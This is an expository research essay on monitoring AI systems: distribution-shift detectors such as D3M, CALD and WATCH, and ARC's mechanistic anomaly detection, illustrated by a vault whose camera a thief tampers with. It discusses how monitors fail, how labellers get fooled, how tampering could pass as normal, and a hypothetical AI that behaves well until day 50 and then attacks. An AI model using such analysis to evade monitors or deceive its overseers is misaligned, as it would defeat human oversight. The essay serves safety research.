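| A picture covers the lens and the scale reads zero | yes | no | no | deleted | "I don't know" |

The drill is the most unusual event so far, so a novelty detector would flag it. The enumeration algorithm does not flag it, because no surviving rule depends on drills. It does stop at the covered lens, where the rules first differ on something that matters.

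The guarantee holds only if the set contains a correct rule. If a thief covers the lens and leaves a stone of the same weight on the pedestal, all three surviving rules output "yes", and the algorithm gives a wrong answer without signaling uncertainty. A larger set of rules makes this error less likely, but the rules disagree more often, including on harmless nights.

### Detectron and D3M

Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a training set, so practical monitors search for one that fits the past data and disagrees with the deployed model on the new cases. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) does this with a method called Detectron. It trains a small group of extra classifiers to stay correct on the training data while disagreeing with the deployed model on as many new cases as possible, then does the same with ordinary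 held-out cases. If the classifiers can disagree with the model much more often on the new cases than on the held-out ones, Detectron raises an alarm.

Detectron requires the training data and a new round of training for every check. D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, requires neither. Its classifier's final layer produces a probability distribution over logits instead of a single set. D3M samples from this distribution to get many slightly different sets of predictions, then compares them with the model's average prediction.

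Suppose a batch has ten patients and D3M draws three sets of predictions, which differ from the average prediction on one, two and four patients. The disagreement rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and D3M keeps the highest, 0.4. Before deployment, it computed the same maximum for many batches of ordinary patients. It raises an alarm if 0.4 is above a high percentile of those values, such as the 95th. Sampling only the last layer yields sets of predictions that mostly agree, so D3M adds randomness when it turns logits into labels.

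Disagreement is only indirect evidence of error. It shows that the past data don't determine the answer, but the deployed model may still be right. The proof that D3M resists false alarms from harmless shifts therefore depends on assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

### How CALD turns disagreement into a test

CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) is a monitor for *prior-fitted networks*, models pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Such a network receives labelled rows and new rows, and predicts the new rows' labels in one pass without training on the task. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested CALD on two of these networks, TabPFN and TabICL, in *When to Trust a PFN*. CALD cannot retrain a second copy of the network, so it adjusts only the *decoder*, the small final part that turns internal features into class probabilities.

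It uses two losses. The *anchor loss* rewards correct answers on a fixed set of labelled, ordinary rows:

L_anchor = average over anchor rows of −log q(y | x),

where q(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the true label y. The *disagreement loss* rewards the network for abandoning its own original predictions on the batch under test:

L_disagree = average over batch rows of (1/(C − 1)) · Σ_{c ≠ ŷ} −log q(c | x),

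where C is the number of classes and ŷ is the original prediction. With two classes and 90% confidence in ŷ, a row contributes −log 0.1, or about 2.30. This falls to 0.69 when the confidence drops to 50%, and to 0.11 when the network is 90% confident in the other class.

The test then runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 ordinary rows and record the network's predictions for them.
2. Adjust the decoder for 50 small steps to reduce L_anchor + L_disagree.
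3. Record the anchor loss at the end, called λ, and reset the decoder.
4. Repeat with fresh ordinary batches until there are 50 values of λ.
5. Do the same with the batch under test, and raise an alarm if its λ falls in the lowest 5% of the recorded values.

A *low* anchor loss is suspicious. If the batch resembles the anchor rows, the decoder can't change its predictions on the batch without making its answers on the anchor rows worse, so λ stays high. If the batch lies elsewhere in the network's feature space, the decoder can change its predictions there and still do well on the anchor rows. The signal comes from this conflict. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the disagreement loss, the AUROC fell to exactly 0.5 on all five datasets they tried.

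Calibration limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%, if the new batch comes from the same distribution as the ordinary ones and the user fixes all settings in advance. With one fixed learning rate, the measured rate was between 6% and 7%. This guarantee does not cover harmless shifts, because a batch from a changed distribution is not interchangeable with the calibration batches. It also does not cover the main results below, because the researchers chose a learning rate for each dataset using batches they knew to be shifted.

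There is also a theorem that λ will be lower under a sufficiently extreme shift, but its condition failed on all ten datasets tested. The predicted conflict between the two losses still appeared on nine of the ten, so the mechanism seems real even where the theorem doesn't apply.

### Fourteen shifts

CALD's main test uses 14 shifts. A shift counts as harmful if it lowered TabPFN's accuracy by more than 4.8 points, and as benign otherwise. The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that each detector flagged when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms on ordinary batches. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

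| Shift | Change in accuracy (points) | CALD with TabPFN | CALD with TabICL | MSP | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign: a low figure is better** | | | | | |
| Adult Income: men to women | +9.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Diabetes Readmission: emergency to planned admissions | +2.3 | 92 | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| Amazon Reviews: new reviewers | −1.5 | 8 | 13 | 22 | 34 |
| Credit Default: university to graduate school | −2.8 | 100 | 24 | 45 | 100 |
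| Folktables: one US state to another | −3.1 | 2 | 58 | 47 | 100 |
| Bank Marketing: summer to late autumn 2008 | −4.4 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CelebA: non-blond women and blond men to blond women and non-blond men | −4.5 | 73 | 3 | 37 | 46 |
| **Harmful: a high figure is better** | | | | | |
| CivilComments: comments that mention identity groups | −7.4 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 91 |
| Camelyon17: tissue slides from another hospital | −8.9 | 19 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
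| Waterbirds: birds on unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 46 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10.1: newly collected photographs | −12.4 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 68 |
| UCI Heart: Cleveland to Hungary | −15.6 | 71 | 71 | 74 | 100 |
| PACS: photographs to art and sketches | −27.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Covertype: forests at higher elevation | −83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Adult Income is the clearest example of data that is new to a network but doesn't make it less accurate. The network was trained on labelled 1994 census records of men, then predicted which women had a high income. Women's working hours, occupations and capital gains were distributed very differently from men's, but far fewer women had high incomes, so "low income" was right more often and accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. Even so, 12 of the 15 baseline detectors flagged every batch, while CALD flagged none.

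The lack of an alarm is weaker evidence for CALD than it looks. Its score separated the women's records from the men's perfectly, but λ rose, and the test only raises an alarm when λ is low. Perhaps the network was more confident about the women, which made its predictions harder to change. All four cases in which λ mostly rose were benign shifts, so the direction of the change may help distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. But the theorem doesn't predict this, and a test for any change in λ would have raised an alarm.

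CALD also raised many false alarms. It flagged nearly all batches on Bank Marketing and on Diabetes Readmission, where accuracy had risen, and each network had other false alarms too. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge these failures but conclude that no baseline matches CALD's balance between detecting harmful shifts and avoiding false alarms. Averaging their figures suggests the advantage is small. CALD with TabICL flagged 43% of batches from benign shifts and MSP flagged 55%, while both flagged 95% of batches from harmful shifts. Without Adult Income, the figures for benign shifts are 50% for CALD and 48% for MSP, so CALD's whole advantage over this very simple score comes from that dataset.

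The cutoff of 4.8 points is also somewhat questionable, because it depends on sample size and not on how much harm an error does. It is the largest drop in accuracy that chance could plausibly explain, calculated as √(ln(1/0.05)/1280), where 1,280 is the number of cases used to measure accuracy. With ten times as many cases, the cutoff would be 1.5 points. If the measured drops stayed the same, Credit Default, Folktables, Bank Marketing and CelebA would then count as harmful, and several of CALD's false alarms would be correct.

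### Why features alone cannot track harm

Nguyen and colleagues explain the remaining false alarms with a short lemma. Let P and Q be the reference and new distributions, and let r be the ratio Q/P for a given case, so that r = 2 means such cases have become twice as common. Let e be 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

drop in accuracy = E_P[(r − 1) · e],

where E_P is the average over the reference distribution. Wherever the model is right, e = 0 and the term disappears. The drop therefore depends only on how much probability enters or leaves the region where the model errs. A detector of distribution shift responds to movement everywhere.

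Suppose that 60% of nights at the vault are clear, 30% are rainy and 10% are foggy, and that the model is always right except in fog, where it is always wrong. Its accuracy is 90%. In the rainy season, 30% of clear weather is replaced by the same amount of rain, which leaves 30% clear, 60% rainy and 10% foggy nights. The ratios are 0.5, 2 and 1, so the drop is

0.6 × (0.5 − 1) × 0 + 0.3 × (2 − 1) × 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 1) × 1 = 0.

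This shift moves 30% of the data, and a good shift detector will report it, but accuracy is still 90%. If the same 30% instead moves from clear weather to fog, fog becomes four times as common and accuracy falls by 0.1 × (4 − 1) × 1 = 0.3, to 60%.

Weather data alone can't establish that a monitor should respond only to fog, because they don't show where the model errs. Suppose the model had instead been wrong in rain and right in fog. The rainy season would then have lowered its accuracy by 30 points. A monitor that receives only weather data gets the same input in both cases and must produce the same result, so it is wrong in one of them.

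A monitor could do better by using labelled reference data to locate the model's errors, as long as the errors stay in the same places. CALD has labels for its anchor rows, but its score still responds to movement anywhere in feature space. Errors can also move to new places. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the correct labels of new batches without changing the inputs, which is a pure concept shift. TabPFN's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of ten datasets, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift.

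They also tried adding a second signal, the drop in the network's confidence. It is the average probability given to the true labels of the anchor rows, minus the average probability of the top prediction in the new batch. If the combined monitor raises an alarm only when both signals do, it can't produce more false alarms than CALD alone. With TabPFN and a fixed learning rate, the results were:

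| Signal | Benign shifts: share of batches passed | Harmful shifts: share of batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CALD's λ | 50% | 80% |
| Drop in confidence | 76% | 97% |
| Both required | 83% | 77% |

The confidence signal beat λ on both counts. This fits MSP's good record in failure detection, since MSP also measures confidence in the top prediction. But if a model is overconfident, the signal would suppress true alarms. It can also raise false ones, as on Bank Marketing, where the network's confidence collapsed while its accuracy fell only a little.

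### Monitoring when labels arrive later

Many of these difficulties shrink if the true answers eventually become known, as they do for hospital readmissions or loan defaults. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses these answers to work out what kind of shift has occurred. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. A moderate shift towards young adults is harmless because the training data cover them well. A shift to a much older population is a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for. A new microbe that is especially severe in children causes a concept shift, because the same age now implies a different risk.

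WATCH scores each new case by how far the prediction was from the true value, then computes what share of earlier scores were at least as large. If nothing has changed, these shares, called p-values, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. WATCH tests this by placing bets that gain on average only if the p-values are spread unevenly. A bet on small p-values, for example, could multiply the stake by 1.5 − p, which is 1.4 for p = 0.1 and 0.6 for p = 0.9. The average factor is 1 if nothing has changed, so the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would bring the stake past that level. WATCH itself spreads its bets over small and large p-values.

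To tolerate harmless covariate shift, WATCH reweights the earlier cases. If young adults were 10% of the reference patients and are now 40%, each earlier young adult counts four times as much as before. A separate monitor tracks the inputs alone and triggers the reweighting. Together, the two monitors suggest a diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Main monitor, after reweighting | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
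| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift, which WATCH has adjusted for |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adjust for |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

In medical spending data, the model's prediction intervals stayed at least as reliable when the kinds of patients changed. A standard betting monitor still raised an alarm, while WATCH adjusted to the change and did not. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes but did for the most severe. After a concept shift in the medical data, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for the risk-tracking test of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

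WATCH is faster partly because it tests whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed in a way that reweighting can't explain, while Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether errors have grown beyond a tolerance. WATCH also bets on large p-values, so a change that improves predictions can set it off. Prinster and colleagues consider concept shifts generally harmful, which is reasonable but not guaranteed. The diagnosis can also mislead when two shifts coincide. If an older population and a new microbe arrive together, both monitors raise alarms and the table lists the population as the cause.

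Prediction-powered monitoring, a proposal from 2026, reduces the number of true labels needed. In the general method, a second model labels everything, and people check a small random sample to correct its bias. Suppose the second model marks 6% of 10,000 answers as wrong. In a sample of 200, it marks 5% as wrong while people mark 8%. The corrected estimate is 6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise, but the correction keeps it unbiased if the people label correctly.

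### When the labeller is fooled too

That proviso is the main obstacle to using this view to oversee AI. Every measure of harm in this section compares the model's answers with labels, and in the vault example the labels come from people who watch the footage. Suppose that on 5 of 100 nights a thief takes the diamond and hangs a picture of it in front of the camera. The labellers write "the diamond is there" for all 100 nights. The human simulator gives the same answers, so its measured error rate is 0%. The direct translator correctly answers "gone" on the five nights, so its measured error rate is 5%. A test for excess risk with a tolerance of 2 percentage points would eventually flag the direct translator but not the human simulator, even though the simulator's answers are the misleading ones.

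Checking for disagreement works better at first. The two reporters differ on the covered lens, so a monitor that considered both would stop there, as the enumeration algorithm did on the third night. But the algorithm then requests a label. A labeller who has only the footage says "yes", and the algorithm deletes the scale rule and the camera-and-scale rule, both of which were right. Only the camera rule remains, so the algorithm has nothing to compare it with and passes every later covered lens without stopping.

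Monitors that need no labels in use, such as D3M and CALD, have the same problem when people tune them. An operator who reviews the alarms by watching the footage will record the covered lens as a false alarm and raise the threshold. Better checks, such as opening the vault to look, help where they are possible, but they help less when an AI's plan is too complicated for people to know what to look for.

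## Judging a new case by whether the usual explanation still holds

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from training cases that people have checked without relying on camera footage, for example by posting guards next to the diamond for a few months. Such checks are often possible even where footage misleads people about new cases. People then find an explanation of why the AI's model predicts a safe-looking diamond in these trusted cases, and check whether it also covers each new case. If the diamond will appear on camera for some other reason, the monitor raises an alarm. Nobody has to label the new cases or know in advance what tampering would look like. Paul Christiano set out the method in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu.

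### Normal reasons and new ones

Let D be the set of trusted cases and x* a new input. The function f runs the AI's model on an input and measures some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Across D, f varies around its average, E[f]. The question is how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D, and how much comes from something new.

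Suppose that f averages 0.6 on D, because the vault is sometimes too dark for a clear picture, and equals 1.0 on the new night, a deviation of 0.4. If the familiar mechanisms (the lamp is on, and its light reflects from a diamond) account for 0.38 of this, the night is normal, even if it looks odd. If they account for only 0.02, almost all of the deviation has an unfamiliar source. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC's Eric Neyman described one way to make this comparison. The explanation for the model's good performance on D will involve certain features of its internal activity, such as the product of three activations. One then tries to predict the model's performance on x* from those features alone, and flags the case if they aren't enough.

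This method should produce fewer false alarms than a novelty detector, because an unusual input passes if the model handles it in the normal way. In the interview with Filan, Xu gives the example of an AI that has learned to add and later receives larger numbers than any in its training data. If it adds them with the same algorithm, they shouldn't be flagged. Similarly, an AI journalist that has never covered a coup can describe one from camera footage as it would any other event, and should be flagged only if it starts making things up.

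The method should also catch some failures on inputs that look ordinary. Xu describes an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and attacks people from then on. Its training ends on day 40, so any explanation of its good behavior in training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation no longer applies. The monitor can then raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the AI is about to do. However, a harmless change of date can set off the same alarm, as with the system first used in 2024.

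Filan doubts that this works at any level of detail. Described in detail, the reasoning of someone learning chess is new, because they have to think about tempo and position for the first time. Described generally enough, it is the same reasoning as before, but so is the reasoning of an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over and finally gets one. Xu accepts the objection. Part of the reply is to monitor less. If f covers only the step from a proposed action to what the camera will show, and not how the AI came up with the action, an original idea for protecting the diamond is not in itself an anomaly. This only narrows the problem, because an original plan may still affect the vault in ways that never occurred in training.

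### What would count as an explanation

ARC wants an account of how the model's weights turn the trusted inputs into this particular pattern of predictions, not of how training shaped the model. Nobody expects to prove that a detailed simulation of physics keeps diamonds where they are, so ARC's main candidate is something weaker than a proof, the *heuristic argument*.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a habit of mathematicians. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, one provisionally treats them as unrelated and estimates

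E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y].

For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime should be about 1/(ln N)². This estimate is open to revision, as a similar case shows. The same reasoning gives the same answer for x and x + 1, until one notices that one of them is always even, so both are prime only when x = 2.

As a simplified example, suppose a picture has ten pixels, each bright half the time. By default, we treat the pixels as independent, so the estimated probability that all ten are bright is 1/1,024. Adding an argument that two of them always match raises the estimate to 1/512. A predicted film of the diamond in the vault has millions of pixels that agree across cameras and from one frame to the next, which would almost never happen if they were independent. An explanation is a set of connections that raises the estimate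 to the frequency with which the model actually predicts such films. One connection might be that light keeps reflecting from the same stable arrangement of atoms, and swapping the diamond breaks that connection.

To make this precise, one needs a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that it should have. For example, its estimates should add up, the order of the arguments shouldn't matter, and it should respect anything that has a proof. They know of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt, *cumulant propagation*, works through a computation step by step, keeping track of averages, covariances and more complicated relations, and counts every relation it doesn't track as zero. This can give impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of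 1, and the covariance is 0.9 both between X and Y and between Y and Z. If the program doesn't track the covariance of X and Z, it calculates

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. Here a better default is available: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance gives 0.42. For more complicated relations, they know of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computing time. A later paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

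The other candidate, from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, swaps internal values between inputs, as interchange interventions do. It treats an explanation as a claim about which swaps leave the model's behavior unchanged. If someone claims that a unit encodes only whether the lamp is on, then replacing its value with one from another night when the lamp was also on should not change the model's predictions. If the predictions do change, the claim was wrong or incomplete. ARC considers this method a plausible substitute for heuristic arguments but expects it to run into similar difficulties.

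Even with a perfect definition, researchers would still have to find explanations for large networks, which ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats as the main technical risk. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm would use it. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, hopes that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it through training. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives this less than a 50–50 chance and adds that ARC has recently spent little time on using explanations to judge what caused a model's outputs.

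A colleague is blunter in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from 2026, writing that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The colleague can't say how the method would work, doubts that anyone else at ARC can, and says it has mostly been set aside while ARC studies why models perform well in training. Four years after the proposal, its central component is still missing. ARC does have a rule for using explanations once they exist, and the rule is definite enough to show where false alarms would come from.

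### The rule for choosing reasons

In the simplest setting, a diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N on the training distribution D. Some of these reasons may be bad, such as sensor tampering, and the overseer doesn't know which. Tampering can appear in the explanation even if D contains none, because the model may still give it a small probability. The overseer assumes only that, because the training data was carefully prepared, the bad reasons together make up at most a share ε of the total probability.

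The rule has three steps:

1. Call a set S of reasons *plausibly good* if it covers all but a share ε of the effect, so that the sum of p_k over S is at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).
2. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, calculate how much of that appearance each plausibly good set explains.
3. Take the lowest of these figures. If some plausibly good set fails to explain the appearance, treat the case as abnormal.

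The rule is safe because step 3 takes the worst case. If the bad reasons make up no more than ε, the set of all good reasons is one of the plausibly good sets. That set explains nothing about a case due entirely to tampering, so the lowest figure is zero and the monitor raises an alarm without the overseer having to identify the good set.

For realistic models, ARC would replace the sets with *sub-explanations*, which keep some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and drop others. The rule must limit which sub-explanations are allowed. If it allowed any single case to be dropped, "everything except what happened last Tuesday" would plausibly be a good sub-explanation but would fail to explain last Tuesday. The same could be done for any case, so every case would look abnormal. ARC therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum, but it has no exact definition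 of the permitted choices.

### A clever defense and a tampered camera

Suppose that the model's explanation for a safe-looking diamond contains four reasons:

| Reason | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond. | 0.9000 |
| A thief tries, and the lock holds. | 0.0994 |
| A thief gets past the lock, and the AI stops the theft with a clever, honest defense. | 0.0005 |
| Someone tampers with the camera. | 0.0001 |

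The probabilities add up to 1. The outcome for the two rare reasons depends on ε:

| ε | A plausibly good set must cover | Without the defense, 0.9995 remains | Without tampering, 0.9999 remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9990 | Enough: the defense is flagged | Enough: tampering is flagged |
| 0.0002 | 0.9998 | Too little: the defense passes | Enough: tampering is flagged |
| 0.00005 | 0.99995 | Too little: the defense passes | Too little: tampering passes |

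The rule treats the honest defense the same as tampering at ε = 0.001 but separates them at 0.0002. If an overly optimistic overseer chooses 0.00005, which is below the true probability of tampering, every plausibly good set has to include tampering, so the monitor lets it through.

The right value of ε lies between 0.0001 and 0.0005, but the overseer doesn't know which reason is the bad one and has to justify ε in some other way. The overseer could, for example, inspect training nights directly. Being 95% confident that tampering happens on fewer than 0.02% of nights would require inspecting about 15,000 nights without finding any tampering. This is feasible in a simulation but would take 41 years in a real vault.

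The result also depends on how finely the explanation divides mechanisms. Suppose it lists the clever defense as ten variants with a probability of 0.00005 each. At ε = 0.0002, a plausibly good set can now leave out any one of them, so the monitor flags the defense again, although nothing about the vault has changed. In ARC's more extreme example, ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important mechanisms keep objects in place, so the rule can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. ARC considers these false alarms mild and manageable. The overseer can reduce ε, or ask the AI for a range of plans whose reasons for success occur about as often as they normally do.

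Neither remedy works for a defense that never occurred in training. Its probability there is zero, so a plausibly good set can leave it out no matter how small ε is. The monitor accepts the new drill from the earlier examples if the AI's response protects the diamond through a mechanism the explanation already contains. If the response is also new, the monitor flags it every time.

### Working too well

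Christiano acknowledges this problem in the original proposal, where he worries that the method may work "too well". A diamond can appear safe for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and the AI stops them, or someone tampers with the sensors. ARC expects the method to distinguish tampering from a successful defense, but it may distinguish a successful defense from the absence of any robbery just as easily. If nobody attempted a robbery during training, a brilliant defense and a hacked camera both depart from the normal reason the diamond appears safe, and the monitor treats both as equally suspicious. Xu points out to Filan that an AI facing its first robber then has no acceptable action.

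The problem is much smaller as long as conditions stay the same. In that case, Xu suggests listing every mechanism that occurred in the trusted data, flagging everything else, and adding each new mechanism to the list once people have found it harmless. With a million trusted cases, Xu expects a false-positive rate of around one in a million. That seems optimistic if there are many rare mechanisms. If 20,000 of the million cases each involved a mechanism that occurred only once, a standard statistical estimate is that about 2% of new cases would involve a mechanism not seen before. If conditions change, the trusted data no longer put any limit on that rate.

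In the comments on ARC's post, Vaniver argued that important cases typically involve doing things for unusual reasons. If someone asks an AI for a cancer cure, the drug can't work "for the normal reason", since no earlier cure exists for comparison. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but may *be* healthy for any reason. This is the right distinction for an overseer who cares whether the human concept is satisfied and not how that came about. But the rule as described can't make this distinction. With a single sensor, every step leading to the picture, from the lock to the lens, is part of one causal chain, and nothing marks where in the chain "the diamond is safe" belongs.

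ARC gives three reasons for pursuing the method anyway, in increasing order of importance. The first is that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be extremely capable. It might find plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond appears on camera in the usual way. How capable such an AI could be depends on how the model is organized internally, which nobody knows yet.

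The second reason concerns *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal, and stops when it no longer needs to. In this case, it may be acceptable to flag everything unusual for people to review. During training, the AI's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it turns against its overseers, that decision changes, which should count as a new mechanism. This approach tolerates false alarms and relies on reviewers being able to handle them. ARC cautions that people may be unable to judge a case even after the alarm, and that a temporary shutdown may itself be dangerous when the stakes are high. But for questions like whether the diamond is safe, ARC agrees that the method must work in new conditions.

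The most important reason is that the problem may be solvable. ARC proposes looking for the common cause of several sensors' readings, and a related idea is to check whether half-finished tampering would make the sensors contradict each other.

### When tampering passes as normal

The opposite failure would be worse, because the monitor would raise no alarm during a theft. Ramana Kumar raised one version of it in response to ARC. The explanation describes the predictor's computation, not the vault. The predictor might contain an internal stand-in for "the object stays put" that matched the human concept on every training case but is something different. In a new case, the stand-in could still apply after the diamond is gone. The explanation would then still hold, even though it would be wrong to translate the stand-in as "the object stays put".

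Christiano answered that this would defeat the rule only if every sub-explanation that covers the training cases also covered the theft, because the rule looks for the worst case. He doubted that this could happen and asked for a concrete example. None of the replies gave one in any detail, but this is weak evidence for his view because nobody has defined an explanation precisely enough to test a candidate.

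A second version concerns computing time. Two mechanisms might differ even though there is no efficient way to tell them apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a random smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for many choices of a. For example, 15 fails when a = 2, because dividing 2¹⁵ by 15 leaves a remainder of 8. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

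A number n passes the test for every a exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. Primes meet this condition trivially, because the only prime factor of a prime n is n itself. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. So primes and Carmichael numbers like 561 pass the same test for different reasons.

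Suppose people know primes only as "the numbers that pass the test", and they ask an AI for a large prime with some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the AI may well return a Carmichael number. Passing the test corresponds to the camera showing a diamond, being prime corresponds to the diamond being in the vault, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering.

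The Rabin–Miller test can distinguish primes from composites such as 561 that pass the Fermat test. It relies on the fact that, modulo an odd prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1. Modulo 561, 67 also squares to 1, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. The test computes the remainder of 2¹⁴⁰ modulo 561, which is 67, and this shows that 561 is not prime. But people had the Fermat test long before they found stronger ones in the 1970s, and ARC sees no obvious way to get from one to the other automatically. Similarly, training might produce a network that predicts camera footage accurately without producing any way to tell real diamonds from faked footage.

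ARC knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. Even so, it gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible computation, and counterexamples are hard to search for without a definition of "different mechanisms".

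If such pairs exist, no reward for honesty could train a direct translator, because training would have no efficient computation to find, and studying the network's internals would not reveal one either. One of ARC's fallbacks is to make the sensors so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier than faking the footage. Overseers would then depend on those physical defenses holding against increasingly capable AIs, which ARC considers highly unstable.

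## Two proposals for letting honest novelty pass

An honest new defense and a tampered camera both depart from the usual reason the diamond appears safe, so ARC's rule flags both. But the defense keeps the diamond in the vault and the sensors work as they always have, whereas tampering gives the sensors something else to record. ARC has considered two ways to detect this difference. One is to look for the point where the causes of several sensor readings meet. The other is to remove part of the AI's plan and check whether the sensors still agree with each other.

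### The nearest common cause

Suppose a camera films the diamond and a pressure plate under it measures its weight. ARC proposes to trace the causes of each reading backwards and place "the diamond is safe" at the first point where they meet. One sensor alone could not show where in the causal chain it belongs.

On a quiet night, that point is the diamond lying safely on the plate. The point is the same when the AI stops a thief by a method nobody has seen before, because the method affects the sensors only by keeping the diamond there. Tampering bypasses this point, since a robber who takes the diamond has to cover the lens and weigh down the plate separately. The robber is also a common cause of the two readings, but a different cause makes the sensors agree on ordinary nights. The proposal therefore still needs trusted data to pick out the right meeting point, but how the diamond came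 to be safe should no longer matter.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Scientists who don't know the rules have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The explanation is that gliders sometimes form by chance and travel from A to B.

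Then a glider gun, a structure that emits one glider after another, appears for the first time. ARC's original rule would flag these gliders because they did not form in the usual way, even though the scientists wanted to detect gliders, not anomalies. The common-cause proposal should accept them, since a single glider still sets off both sensors. It should reject cases where two separate gliders happen to hit A and B at the right times. Similarly, ARC hopes to recognize a real strawberry even if delivering it took a complicated military campaign, and to reject a convincing fake.

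### Explaining each reading but not their agreement

To turn this into a test, one needs a measure of how much the sensors agree. Let C be 1 if the camera shows the diamond and 0 otherwise, and let W be 1 if the plate shows the right weight and 0 otherwise. Suppose the diamond is safe on 90% of trusted nights and the sensors are perfect. Their covariance is

Cov(C, W) = E[CW] − E[C] · E[W] = 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09.

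This equals the variance of "the diamond is safe", which is 0.9 × 0.1, so changes in the diamond's safety account for all of the agreement. If the diamond had been safe on every trusted night, the covariance would be 1 − 1 = 0, leaving nothing to explain. The trusted data must therefore include nights when the diamond was gone and both sensors showed it.

Rare tampering barely changes the covariance. If a robber takes the diamond and fools both sensors on one night in 10,000, the true covariance is 0.0899. An explanation that ignores tampering gives 0.09, which is off by about 0.1%.

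ARC's search then works as follows:

1. Explain why both sensors so often look good on trusted nights, and break the explanation into links. Some links lead to a single reading, such as "tampering makes the camera look good". Others lead to the agreement, such as "variation in safety makes the sensors vary together".
2. Consider every partial explanation that still accounts for all but a share ε of the joint pattern on trusted nights, as in the original rule.
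3. Discard any that can't explain, for the new night, why the camera looks good and, separately, why the plate does.
4. Among those left, find the one that explains the least of the agreement between the sensors on the new night. If it leaves the agreement unexplained, flag the case.

Step 3 is the new part. The table shows its effect when ε is 1%.

| New night | Links left out | Covariance explained on trusted nights | Both readings explained tonight? | Agreement explained tonight? |
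|---|---|---|---|---|
| New defense | The defense keeps the diamond safe | About 0.09 | No: inadmissible | |
| New defense | Safety makes the sensors agree | About 0: inadmissible | | |
| New defense | Tampering makes the sensors agree | About 0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering | Tampering affects the camera and the plate | About 0.09 | No: inadmissible | |
| Tampering | Tampering makes the sensors agree | About 0.09 | Yes | No: flag |

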